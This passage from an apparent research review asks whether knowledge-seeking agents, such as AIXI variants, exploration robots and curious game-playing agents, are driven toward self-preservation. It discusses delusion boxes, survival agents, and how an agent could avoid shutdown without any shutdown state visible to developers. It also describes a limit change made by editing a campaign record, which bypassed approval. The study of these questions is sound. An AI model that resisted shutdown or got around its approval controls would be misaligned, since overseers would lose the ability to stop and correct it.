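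*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a real laboratory where the criteria for ending a campaign are separate from the controls for stopping the agent. The agent reads the campaign's stopping criteria and chooses which chemical samples to measure, within limits that a researcher has approved. The researcher can withdraw permission at any time, and an emergency stop overrides the other controls. Conventional software checks every request before it reaches the instrument, so the stop doesn't depend on how much the agent expects to learn from another measurement.

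In a campaign with 28 samples, the software automatically refused 12 requests in the first 52 minutes, including one that the agent made before the researcher enabled it to run experiments. The campaign was a weak test of whether the agent would stop by itself, because the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval process. The researcher wanted this change, but it showed that anyone or anything able to edit the record could change the limit without approval.

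## What do formal models of knowledge-seeking agents say about survival?

The planners described so far had a short list of possible faults and a few tests. Theorists have also studied agents that consider every world a computer program could simulate, including some whose only goal is to learn. Nobody can build these agents, because no computer could finish the calculations. But proofs about them let us study the goal itself, separately from how skilfully a particular machine pursues it.

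Most formal models of knowledge-seeking agents are variations on AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown program that receives actions and returns observations and rewards. It starts by giving every possible program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, so simpler environments count for more. Each observation rules out the programs that would have returned something else. The agent then works out the expected reward of every plan up to its horizon, averaging over the remaining programs, and takes the first action of the best plan.

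*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent in which a measure of learning replaces the external reward. The agent needs no teacher, and its only goal is to explore its world completely.

The agent's utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total starting probability of all the programs that fit the history h, so it scores higher as it rules out more programs. With eight equally likely programs, ρ(h) starts at 1, falls to 1/2 when an observation rules out four of them, and ends at 1/8 when only one is left. If the programs involve no randomness, −log₂ ρ(h) is exactly the information gained since the start, which is three bits when one program is left.

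When observations are random, −ρ(h) can rise without the agent learning anything. For example, each flip of a fair coin halves the probability of the history. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tested this in a simulated maze where one tile paid out rewards at random. In the simpler of its two set-ups, the agent's only uncertainty was where that tile was. Agents that maximized −ρ(h) or −log ρ(h) found the tile and stayed there, because its payouts were the only thing they still couldn't predict. An agent that maximized information gain wandered at random after finding the tile, because its expected information gain was zero for every action.

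*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines this information-gain version, called KL-KSA, and shows that it doesn't treat noise as information. The choice of measure also affects how long an agent has an incentive to continue. Coin flips stay unpredictable, so an agent that seeks unpredictable observations always loses something by being stopped, while an information-gain agent loses less and less as it learns.

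Orseau and colleagues also show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Such a trap is close to the absorbing state described in earlier sections, so this result is the most direct formal support for the idea that an information-seeking agent avoids termination.

### What if the environment can rewrite the agent?

AIXI is modeled as separate from its environment, so nothing in the environment can alter the agent itself. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring dropped this assumption in two papers from 2011. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, they let an agent modify its own code, which introduced a form of mortality because the agent could stop pursuing its original goal.

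In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) let the environment read and write the agent's code. At each step, an outside computer runs whatever the code currently is. In this model, the agent dies when its code is replaced with code that no longer pursues the original goal. Observations continue to arrive, but the original agent no longer chooses the actions.

The agents in this paper can also use a "delusion box", a device that changes observations before they reach the agent. The agent programs the box itself, so it could make every reading look like good news. Ring and Orseau compare four agents:

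| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it rely on the delusion box? | Does it become a survival agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward signals | Yes | Yes, in a special case |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a fixed goal, preferably soon | Yes | Often, depending on the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its own observations | Yes | Nearly |
| Knowledge-seeking | Knowledge at a date some way ahead | No | No |

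The reward-seeking agent can set the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it would average a reward of r without using the box, and believes with probability P that the box exists. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P · r + (1 − P), which assumes the agent gets the maximum reward at every step if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is one half, this threshold is two thirds.

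The knowledge-seeking agent gains almost nothing by using a box to replace its real observations with ones it wrote itself. Those observations can't rule out any hypotheses about the world behind the box. The agent learns little except that the box exists, so it does better by letting real observations through.

Ring and Orseau add a fifth agent, the survival agent, as a benchmark for studying survival. It scores 1 for every step on which its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise, so it explores only as much as helps keep its code unchanged. They describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes a certain action, then restores it. After enough of these deletions, the survival agent never takes that action again, even if the action has since become harmless.

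They then show that the reward-seeking agent can be equivalent to this survival agent. In their special case, the agent's code can only be replaced by a simple program that always does the same thing and sets the delusion box to output zeros. The original code uses the box to receive a reward of 1 at every step, while the replacement receives 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. Since the two agents also have the same horizon, they behave identically.

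This result applies to an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove it. The set-up also lets the agent keep receiving real information alongside the false rewards. The prediction-seeking agent, by contrast, has to replace its observations to make them predictable, so it can't see threats coming.

### Is the knowledge-seeker a survival agent too?

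Ring and Orseau's Statement 7 is that the knowledge-seeking agent cannot be reduced to a survival agent. Their argument uses a simpler agent, which scores 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction and 0 otherwise. To match the survival agent, this surprise-seeker would have to score 1 exactly when its code is intact. That requires two things:

1. Whenever it scores 1, its code is intact. This holds, because they assume that a replaced agent receives only predictable zeros, which can't surprise it.
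2. Whenever its code is intact, it scores 1. This fails, because an intact agent can still receive an observation that it predicted correctly.

The paper labels these two directions the wrong way round, but the reasoning for each is clear. Survival alone isn't enough, because an intact agent that learns nothing gets no utility.

This argument is informal, and Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. It has two gaps. First, it uses the surprise-seeker in place of the knowledge-seeker without proving that the result carries over. Second, two agents with different utility functions can still behave identically, for example in a world where every intact agent learns something at every step.

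Suppose an agent has 20 steps and can spend them in an empty room, where it is safe, or in a laboratory. Each test in the laboratory yields one bit of information and then has a 10% chance of destroying the agent. An agent that values only survival chooses the room. An agent that maximizes information gain chooses the laboratory, where it expects to gain 8.8 bits but has only a 12% chance of surviving all 20 tests.

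Now suppose the agent can spend the first step safely fitting a shield that cuts the risk of each test to 2%. This uses up one test, but the agent expects 15.9 bits from the other 19, so it fits the shield. Its chance of surviving to the end rises to 68%. The agent protects itself here only because it learns more by doing so. Ring and Orseau similarly conclude that their knowledge-seeking agent tries to survive so that it can continue to choose informative actions, and that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous".

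The equations contain another difference between the knowledge-seeking and survival agents, which the paper doesn't discuss. When something replaces an agent's code, the new code chooses the actions, but the original agent's planning still scores the results with the original utility function. A replacement that chose experiments equally well would therefore not lower the knowledge-seeker's score. The survival agent would lose its whole score, because it values only its exact original code. The earlier recursion has the same effect, since a planner that counts what its successor learns becomes indifferent to being replaced by an equally good one.

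In these models, termination is a loss for the knowledge-seeker, and the agent acts to avoid it when it can do so with little sacrifice. The models are much less informative about whether an agent would resist people, because they contain no people. The environment is a program, and a code change made by a worried operator looks no different from one caused by a hardware fault. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent might reach safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, but they are discussing the goal-seeking agent, not the knowledge-seeker, and they don't derive any of the three strategies.

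### Death as missing probability

Some programs return observations for a while and then run forever without returning another. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them among the programs it considers. As a result, its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than one.

Martin and colleagues interpret this shortfall as a chance of dying. They prove that it affects the value of any plan exactly as an absorbing state with zero reward would, because a future with zero reward adds nothing to the total, whether or not the model includes it.

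The agent can therefore avoid being shut down without representing shutdown anywhere, so a developer who searched its model for a "shut down" state with a score attached might not find one.

The same zero explains their two theorems about avoiding and seeking certain death. Certain death is worth zero, and they assume that some other action has a nonzero value. If no reward is ever negative, that action must be worth more than zero, so the agent prefers it to death. If every reward is negative, the action must be worth less than zero, so the agent prefers death.

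The first theorem covers only actions that are certain to be fatal. An agent with non-negative rewards may still accept a high risk of death if the reward is large enough. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2, but each use has a 50% chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. If each step counts half as much as the one before, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1 and always choosing the dangerous one has a value of 2/3. But if the risk is less than one in three, the dangerous action is better.

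Wyeth and Hutter also question whether missing probability means death. A program that stops making predictions might just be a poor model of a world that continues. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. One cautious way to plan under that ignorance is to assume the worst outcome.

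For rewards that are never negative and can be zero, the worst possible future is zero reward forever, which gives the same value as death. The agent behaves the same way under both interpretations. If rewards are negative, the worst future is a long run of the most negative ones, so an agent that assumes the worst no longer has a reason to seek the end. The second theorem therefore depends on reading the missing probability as death and scoring it as zero. (The death interpretation remains in use: *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adopts it too, and counts no rewards after the agent dies.)

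Another option is to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) does this for knowledge-seeking agents and gives an example of what can go wrong without rescaling. The agent is in one of two equally likely worlds. Action α returns nothing and ends the world nine times out of ten. The rest of the time, it returns a 0 in one world and a 1 in the other. In both worlds, action β returns a 0 half the time and ends the world the other half.

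Only α can reveal which world the agent is in. But without rescaling, an agent that seeks unpredictable observations gives α a score of 0.43 and β a score of 0.5. It chooses β, from which it can learn nothing, because the formula wrongly counts uncertainty about whether the world will end as information worth seeking.

Rescaling fixes this, but it also removes the 90% chance of ending the world from the agent's calculations. The agent now values α at a full bit, as if it were certain to get an answer, when the true expected gain is a tenth of a bit. An agent with rescaled probabilities can still avoid a trap that appears in its model as an ordinary state with nothing left to learn, but it can't avoid an ending that appears only as missing probability.

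### Does the self-preservation theorem apply to information?

Martin and colleagues prove their theorems for rewards and don't discuss information gain, so applying the results to a knowledge-seeking agent requires an inference, though a fairly small one.

The proof needs only the probabilities that the agent plans with, so it also applies to an agent that is uncertain about its environment. This matters because both theorems assume an agent that knows its environment, and such an agent would have no information to gain. If an uncertain agent is sure that an action would end its campaign before it received any result, that action has a value of zero. Since information gain is never negative, any action that the agent expects to learn from has a positive value, and the agent prefers it.

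The requirement that some other action has a non-zero value is now met when there is something left to learn. When there is nothing left to learn, all actions have zero value, as they did for the information-gain agent in the maze.

Penalties can reverse the result, as subtracting three bits from every test did earlier. If a laboratory deducts 0.2 nats an hour from its planner's score for electricity, even when idle, and the best remaining test yields 0.1 nats an hour, the planner would favour whatever ends the deductions, including a test that wrecks the equipment. If it can stop without a penalty, it has no need to wreck the equipment.

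The way a designer writes the utility can also reverse it. Orseau's −ρ(h) is always negative. In Ring and Orseau's model this is harmless, because observations never stop, and adding one to every score would change nothing. Combine it with an ending that scores zero, however, and the end becomes better than any amount of knowledge. Here are three ways to score an agent with eight equally likely hypotheses, once it has found the right one:

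| Score at each step | While running, with everything known | After the end | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ρ(h) | −1/8 | 0 | Seeks the end |
| 1 − ρ(h) | 7/8 | 0 | Avoids the end |
| Information gained at that step | 0 | 0 | Has no preference |

The first two rows differ only by a constant, but the first agent seeks its own end and the second avoids it. The second agent keeps avoiding it even after learning everything, because it is credited at every step for what it already knows. The third agent is credited only for what is new. A designer who wants the incentive to fade as the agent succeeds should therefore reward each gain in knowledge once, rather than reward the agent for holding knowledge.

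Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to find a way. They acknowledge that an agent trying to destroy itself is also dangerous. The device has a further drawback for a knowledge-seeker, which would try to stop before it had learned anything useful.

Even with the right sign, an agent can protect itself only against dangers it believes in, and surviving exposure to a danger weakens that belief. Suppose it starts out evenly divided between a world that kills it 10% of the time at each step and an identical but safe one. After it survives 20 steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of only 11%. Survival doesn't weaken its belief in dangers it has always avoided, so Martin and colleagues describe such an agent as learning that it will live forever, but not that it is immortal. For example,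 an agent that has always stayed away from a cliff gets no evidence that jumping is safe, so it can continue to treat the jump as fatal.

### Why does curiosity kill some agents?

One result seems to point the other way. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that explores thoroughly enough will almost certainly end up destroyed or incapacitated.

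"Thoroughly enough" has a precise meaning here. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected reward eventually approaches the best achievable from its current position. A weaker version requires this only on average over time. An agent stuck in a trap still meets the standard if no agent could do better from inside the trap.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

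1. The agent meets this standard for every computable environment, so it can't dismiss any of them in advance.
2. The true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to nearly maximal rewards forever.
3. The environment continues, with no reset after a mistake.

Under these assumptions, any event the agent could cause either happens or eventually moves out of its reach. This means the agent either is destroyed or eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer harm itself.

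The proof starts from the assumption that the agent gives up on some course of action after a number of attempts, say 50. Some computable environment matches the agent's experience so far, but in it the 51st attempt leads to maximal rewards forever. The agent can't tell this environment from its actual one, and its guarantee has to hold in both, so it must try again. The same argument applies after any number of attempts, so the agent must make infinitely many. If each attempt at some course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%.

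This doesn't contradict the results about avoiding death, because they concern a different kind of agent. To guarantee asymptotic optimality, an agent must test even extremely unlikely possibilities. An agent that maximizes expected value weighs each possibility by its probability, so it can decide that a test isn't worth the risk.

Cohen and colleagues show this with a reward-seeking agent that can take a safe reward of 1/2 or press a button that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 after that. There is a 50% chance that the button will never give a reward. At the start, pressing it once and then playing safe if it fails is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying. If the button fails at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another press is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying. The agent isn't asymptotically optimal because it might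 miss out on a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable.

The same reasoning applies to information. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that jumping off a cliff is harmless. If it jumps and survives, it gains about ten bits, because the result is so surprising. If it dies, it learns nothing. The expected gain from jumping is therefore about 0.01 bits. If the agent can safely gain another ten bits elsewhere, it expects to gain 0.02 bits in total by jumping first and 10.01 by jumping last.

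The agent therefore puts off the jump, but it jumps if it runs out of other things to learn. Maximizing information delays dangerous experiments but doesn't rule them out, as with the test that broke the instrument in the 16-fault example. If the agent's world offers enough to study, the delay could last indefinitely.

Two agents covered by the theorem, BayesExp and Inq, do explore by maximizing expected information gain, but much still depends on the rest of their design. BayesExp pursues reward most of the time, but begins a burst of exploration whenever it expects to gain more than a certain amount of information, and this threshold falls towards zero. Once the safe sources of information run out, even the small amount the agent could learn from a dangerous action will probably exceed the threshold eventually. Each burst also has a limited length, so the agent ignores whatever it could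 have learned afterwards.

Cohen and colleagues ran both agents in a simulated 10-by-10 grid, where each square had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap with a penalty of 30 at every step. The agents planned only six steps ahead and explored until they fell into traps. A third asymptotically optimal agent, which explored by picking one hypothesis at a time and acting as if it were true, did the same.

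An agent called Mentee did better than all three. It hands control to a mentor when it expects to gain enough information from exploring. In this test, the mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps, and over 20 simulations it earned more reward than the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under suitable discounting, Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor while handing over control less and less often. They don't prove that it is safe overall, since it could still make a fatal mistake while pursuing reward on its own.

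## Do information-seeking robots protect themselves from failure?

Robots that explore mines, burning buildings and contaminated sites are the clearest practical example of the problem, because a destroyed robot can't take any more measurements. Engineers often program such robots to maximize information. Whether the robots then avoid danger depends largely on whether the score for a measurement accounts for the chance that the robot won't survive to make it.

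In *A Multi-robot Control Policy for Information Gathering*, Schwager, Dames and colleagues (2011) describe robots that use noisy sensors to search for targets among hazards whose positions they don't know. The robots keep moving in the direction that most increases the mutual information (expected information gain) between the targets' positions and the next measurements. This calculation includes the probability that a hazard destroys a robot at each location. Dangerous locations score lower because a measurement there may never arrive. The same objective therefore covers both avoiding failure and taking useful measurements, without a separate penalty for danger.

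The follow-up paper *A decentralized control policy for adaptive information gathering in hazardous environments* (Dames, Schwager and colleagues, 2012) removed the need for a central computer. Its approximation works because sensors and hazards affect only a limited area.

### How the chance of failure enters the formula

The simplest version of the formula comes from Otte and Sofge, in *Path Planning for Information Gathering with Lethal Hazards and No Communication*. Their robots search for survivors of a disaster and can't use radio, so everything a robot has seen is lost unless it reaches an upload site. The expected information about survivors from a path is:

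P(robot survives the path) · I(X; Y)

Here X is where the survivors are, Y is the set of readings along the path, and I(X; Y) is the mutual information between them. Suppose a room has a 50% chance of containing a survivor and the robot's sensor is perfect. Checking the room provides one bit of information if the room is safe, and an average of 0.6 bits if the robot has a 40% chance of being destroyed before it reports.

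This assumes that the team can tell a destroyed robot from a working one that found nobody. If both are silent, the same check gives only about 0.4 bits, because silence no longer means that the room is empty.

Schwager and colleagues' robots avoid hazards even though they look only one step ahead. The greedy selector in the 16-fault example never avoided them, because it got its reading before the instrument broke. A robot that may fail before it reports could lose its next reading, so even a greedy robot has a reason to be careful. But it protects only that reading. Suppose ten safe rooms are worth 0.5 bits each, and a dangerous room, which the robot has a 0.6 chance of surviving, is worth an expected 0.6 bits. The greedy robot enters the dangerous room first and expects 0.6 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.6 bits in total. A robot that planned the whole search would leave the dangerous room until last and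 expect 5 + 0.6 = 5.6 bits.

Otte and Sofge compared planning whole paths with three alternatives, on simulated maps with 10 hazards and 20 survivors. Planning whole paths worked best, followed by looking one step ahead and then walking at random. The worst method planned whole paths but ignored the chance that a robot would be destroyed. When a robot failed to return, the system had no new information about survivors, so the same path still looked best, and it kept sending robots down that path until one got through.

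A robot can still take serious risks when its formula includes survival. Late in one run, the system had located all the hazards and 19 of the 20 survivors. As with the risky test, it took the dangerous step last, sending robots into a square with a known hazard because there was still something to learn there about survivors. The hazard destroyed half of the robots that entered.

### When losing a robot is informative

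The formula gives a lost robot a value of zero because its readings about survivors never arrive. But its failure to return is evidence of where the hazards are. Otte and Sofge let the operator reward this information too, with separate weights for information about survivors and hazards.

The second kind of information can lead a planner to send robots into danger. Suppose hazards always destroy a robot that enters their square, and robots never fail for other reasons. Sending a robot into a square with a 50% chance of a hazard yields one bit of information, whether or not the robot comes back. A square with a 10% chance yields only 0.47 bits on average. A planner that values only hazard information therefore chooses the first square, where the robot is five times as likely to be destroyed.

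This is consistent with the earlier argument that termination has zero value. The robot gains no information after it is destroyed, but the base station still gains some, and the objective counts what the base station gains. Otte and Sofge also assume that the operator can replace lost robots at negligible cost.

### The most informative path may be fatal

Srivastava and colleagues tested what happens when the information score doesn't account for the robot's survival. They simulated a 15-by-15 grid with hazards in some squares. The robot's sensor detects 90% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe squares.

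The robot starts from a base, chooses a path and measures each square along it. In the main experiment, a hazard has a 70% chance of destroying a robot that meets it, and robots can also break down for unrelated reasons. Either kind of failure ends the path, so the robot never observes the remaining squares. The earlier readings still count, and the next deployment starts from the base. Each run has 40 deployments.

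Every robot in the comparison has the same planner, sensor and way of updating its beliefs. Only the score for a path changes:

- expected information alone;
- expected information minus η · R, the earlier penalty for the path's risk R;
- expected information, but only for paths on which R stays below a limit;
- a "behavioural" score, which distorts probabilities with a formula from research on how people perceive risk.

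When the behavioural parameter α is 0.8, for example, a 5% risk counts as about 9%. The score distorts the information measure similarly, but it does not change the robot's beliefs.

| Score for a path | Uncertainty removed (nats) | Robots lost in 40 deployments | Robots lost to hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone | 41.7 | 21.2 | 14.6 |
| Information minus 2R | 38.9 | 16.2 | 8.0 |
| Behavioural, α = 0.8, η = 2 | 18.5 | 11.8 | 3.2 |
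| Information, with R at most 0.35 | 8.2 | 10.0 | 1.3 |

The simple penalty cut losses to hazards by 45% and reduced the information gathered by only 7%. Stricter caution reduced it much more, and Srivastava and colleagues note that tight limits can stop exploration altogether. The robots that ignored danger lost more than half of their deployments but still gathered the most information.

A second set of simulations varied the layout, number and deadliness of the hazards, with similar results. Information alone removed 44.2 nats of uncertainty and lost 19.9 robots, while the simple penalty removed 41.7 and lost 15.2. (The behavioural score with α = 1 is mathematically the same as the simple penalty, and it removed 42.1 nats. Differences of about half a nat are therefore probably noise.)

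### Where the robot switches to the safer path

Suppose one path is both more informative and more dangerous than another. With the simple penalty, the robot switches to the safer path once η exceeds:

η* = (difference in information) / (difference in risk)

If the first path offers 2.0 nats with a 60% risk and the second offers 1.2 nats with a 20% risk, the boundary η* is 0.8/0.4 = 2 nats. The weight is in effect the amount of information treated as equal in value to a robot. Srivastava and colleagues derive the same boundary for the behavioural score, using its distorted values for information and risk. They recommend no universal setting and leave the choice to whoever decides how much risk is acceptable for a mission.

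With η at zero, no level of risk makes the robot switch, because its score adds up the information from every square on the path as if the robot were certain to reach them all. In one illustrative run, the information-only robot planned eight observations and failed after making one. A robot using the behavioural score took a safer path and made all eight.

A score that took survival into account would multiply the information from each square by the chance of getting there:

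S₁ · I₁ + S₂ · I₂ + … + S₈ · I₈

Here I₁ is the expected information from the first square and S₁ is the chance that the robot survives to measure it. Suppose the robot must choose between two paths of eight squares. Each square on the dangerous path offers one unit of information and then has a 20% chance of destroying the robot. Each square on the safer path offers 0.6 units with a 2% risk. The plain score is 8 for the dangerous path and 4.8 for the safer one, so the robot takes the dangerous path. With survival included, the scores are 4.2 and 4.5, so it takes the safer path.

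None of the four scores in the comparison accounts for how many future observations the robot would lose by failing. Subtracting η · R lowers a dangerous path's score, but R is the same wherever on the path the danger lies. A robot that fails on the last square loses no further observations, while one that fails on the first may lose seven.

Even under the corrected score, a robot's survival would matter only for its current path. The next deployment goes ahead whether or not the robot returns, so losing it has no effect on later learning. A successor can do everything the lost robot would have done, so C − W is zero. Losing a robot costs money, but that isn't a loss of information, so a designer has to add the cost separately.

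### Surviving long enough to deliver

Failure costs much more when nobody replaces the robot and its unreported data disappears with it, as in the building-mapping simulations by Kim and colleagues. Their failure-aware method, PRoID-Safe, tells a robot to return to base when:

Γ_now · S_now > α · Γ_pred · S_pred

Γ_now is the delivery rate if a robot returns now, and Γ_pred is the rate if it explores further first. S_now and S_pred are the corresponding chances of survival. The factor α, which is unrelated to the behavioural α, stops robots from turning back too readily.

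Suppose that at step 600 a robot carries 1,000 squares of new map and is 100 steps from base, so Γ_now is 10. Exploring first would take 300 steps in total and bring back 3,300 squares, so Γ_pred is 11. With α = 1 and no allowance for failure, the robot explores. In the milder of the two failure settings, it has a 60.2% chance of lasting until step 700 and a 47.7% chance of lasting until step 900. Multiplying each rate by the matching chance gives 6.0 for returning now and 5.2 for exploring first, so a robot that allows for failure returns.

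To isolate the effect of the survival terms, Kim and colleagues also ran the method without them, using teams of two to five robots in both failure settings. Adding the terms increased the share of the map delivered in all eight cases, by 2.1 to 8.8 percentage points. The largest gain was for teams of two in the milder setting, from 34.0% to 42.8%.

Caution therefore increased the information delivered here, but it reduced the information gained in Srivastava and colleagues' simulations. How much an information-seeker benefits from protecting itself depends on how much information it would lose by failing.

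### Caution that designers add by hand

Some designers accept that failure ends learning but still program caution separately. *DORA* (Vielfaure, Arseneault and colleagues, 2021) describes teams of robots that explore an area with hidden sources of radiation. In its model, a failed robot has zero chance of finding useful information. The paper argues that avoiding danger and gaining information can conflict in the short term but support each other in the long term, because a robot that stays out of danger has more chances to learn.

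Vielfaure and colleagues' robots don't work out for themselves that avoiding radiation lets them keep exploring. Finding the best directions across the whole map at every step would take too much computing power, so each robot considers only the neighbouring squares. It then adds up three movements: away from radiation, towards squares that no robot has visited recently, and away from obstacles. In the simulations, the researchers gave these movements weights of 2, 1 and 1. The radiation weight substitutes for looking further ahead. If it were zero, the robot would ignore radiation entirely, even though a failure would still end its exploration.

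A rule that designers write by hand can also make robots less careful over time. Srivastava, Suresh and Nieto-Granda (2025), in *Behaviorally Adaptive Multi-Robot Hazard Localization in Failure-Prone, Communication-Denied Environments*, adjust a team's caution according to how many robots it has lost. The formula makes the robots cautious at first and bolder as losses mount. The reasoning is that early failures may be the only sign of danger, and bolder exploration then helps the team find out which areas are unsafe. (The paper also says that the rule favours safer paths as failures accumulate, which is the opposite of what the formula does.)

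### Do these robots show that an information-seeker would resist people?

Research on information-seeking robots supports the first two of the three claims: failure has a cost for a robot that values information, and a robot whose objective includes that cost will act to avoid it. The support is limited because the robots that weight information by their chance of survival mostly protect the next reading, the current path or the data they are carrying. Few of them calculate the value of a long future of exploration, which the general argument about continuation value depends on.

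These robots provide no evidence for the third claim, because none of them faces a person who is trying to stop it. They protect themselves from fire, radiation, unstable ground and worn-out parts by taking another route or returning early. Everyone involved wants them to do this, since losing a robot is expensive and may also mean losing the location of a survivor. Recalling one of Kim and colleagues' robots would also be quite different from destroying it, because a robot that returns to base delivers its data.

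## Did curious game-playing agents learn to avoid game over?

The robots in the previous section had estimates of where the danger was, and engineers decided how it affected the score. Curious game-playing agents start without such estimates, and no one sets a penalty for dying. They learn by trial and error, and some of them have still learned to stay alive.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran the founding experiment. Their agents received only an intrinsic reward, which an agent computes for itself instead of getting it from the game. At each step, one neural network condenses the screen into a list of numbers. Another network predicts the numbers for the next screen, given the current screen and the agent's action. The reward is the size of the mistake:

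r = ‖ f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁) ‖²

Here xₜ is the current screen, aₜ is the action, f is the prediction, and φ(xₜ₊₁) is a condensed version of the actual next screen. The predicting network keeps learning from what the agent sees, so a scene usually gives less reward each time it appears. To keep getting reward, the agent has to reach scenes it can't yet predict.

The experiment covered 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two robot tasks and two mazes. During training, the agents received neither the game's score nor any signal that a game had ended. The researchers used the score only to check how well the agents played. Most results are averages of three runs with different random seeds.

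Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. For the full set of Atari games, the researchers therefore condensed the screen in two other ways: with a network left at its random starting values, and with a network trained to work out which action connects two successive screens. Agents with the trained network scored better than random play in 75% of the games, and agents with the random network did so in 70%. (The paper's appendix gives about 71% and 67% for most of the training period.)

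Curiosity did not always lead to higher scores. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues say that this happens when the score is unrelated to exploration or when the agent explores inefficiently. In Pong, the games grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was keeping the ball in play instead of winning points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that they broke the emulator.

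### Why would a curious agent avoid losing?

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder for the agent to predict. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall. The agent has seen that wall many times and predicts it well, so it earns little reward until it has broken the wall up again.

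According to Burda and colleagues, death has no special status for such an agent, which has a reason to avoid it only when it is boring. Boring here means predictable. In terms of value, a game over replaces the agent's present situation with the start of the game:

loss from a game over = V(present situation) − V(start of the game)

An agent in its first few games loses little by dying, because the opening is nearly as new to it as anything further on. It loses more once it can predict the opening, which usually takes many game overs. But an agent that has exhausted everything within reach may gain by dying, because starting again can offer more novelty than staying.

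In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues trained an agent from curiosity alone on the first level of Super Mario Bros., then let it continue learning the same way on the third. It got stuck at a hard point, and because it had already learned to predict everything before that point, its reward fell almost to zero. Its play then deteriorated, and the average distance it covered dropped from 319 to 98. Either earlier deaths or aimless wandering could explain the drop, and the distances alone don't distinguish between them.

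The evidence that boredom makes agents avoid death is weaker than the evidence on scores. Burda and colleagues report that their agents avoided dying, but they did not test this behaviour separately. They also plot the average length of an episode, meaning one attempt at a game, for eight Atari games and Mario. But length is an ambiguous measure, because in Pong it mostly reflects how long the ball stays in play.

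Someone could test the explanation directly by changing Breakout so that every new game starts with a different random pattern of bricks. Losing would then lead to a less familiar screen, so if the explanation is right, the agent should take less care to avoid losing.

### Why did the researchers hide the end of the game?

Learning agents normally receive an end-of-episode signal, a flag that marks the end of an attempt. The agent counts no reward after that point, so it values everything after death at zero. This flag can lead an agent to avoid dying even if it has no curiosity.

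Suppose the agent receives one point at every step, and γ is 0.99. With the flag, surviving another 100 steps is worth about 63 points and dying now is worth nothing, so the agent learns to survive. Without the flag, the points continue into the next game and the total is 100 whether or not the agent dies, so a constant reward gives it no reason to prefer either.

Burda and colleagues point out that a constant reward for staying alive is enough for an agent to score highly in Breakout, because a longer game means more broken bricks. Prediction error is never negative, so using it as the reward while keeping the flag would also favour survival, as the earlier theorem on reward signs implies. The researchers removed the flag so that any remaining avoidance of game over would have to come from what the agent could see after a restart.

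They add that earlier experiments without external rewards had neglected this problem. That complicates a result from Pathak and colleagues, whose Mario agent learned from curiosity alone to cross more than 30% of the first level, dodging and killing enemies on the way. Pathak and colleagues suggest the agent may have learned this because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, so its curiosity runs out. But they also say that the agent receives no further rewards when it falls into a pit 38% of the way through the level. If the learning algorithm counted no rewards after death, the agent had a reason to dodge enemies even if the opening wasn't boring.

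Jumping the same pit takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, which the agent never managed, so it had no evidence that there was anything to explore on the other side. Its estimate of what it would lose by dying could therefore reflect only the kind of novelty it had already encountered.

### How far does "do not die" get by itself?

Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features*, trained an agent on the reward that the flag might have implicitly added. Their "do not die" agent kept the end-of-episode signal and got a small constant reward at every step. They compared its scores on 47 Atari games with those of the curious agents from the large-scale study. On their scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100.

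| Agent | Median score | Mean score | Games above random play | Games at human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not die" | 0.69 | 57.65 | 26 | 8 |
| Curious, trained network | 8.46 | 24.51 | 34 | 5 |
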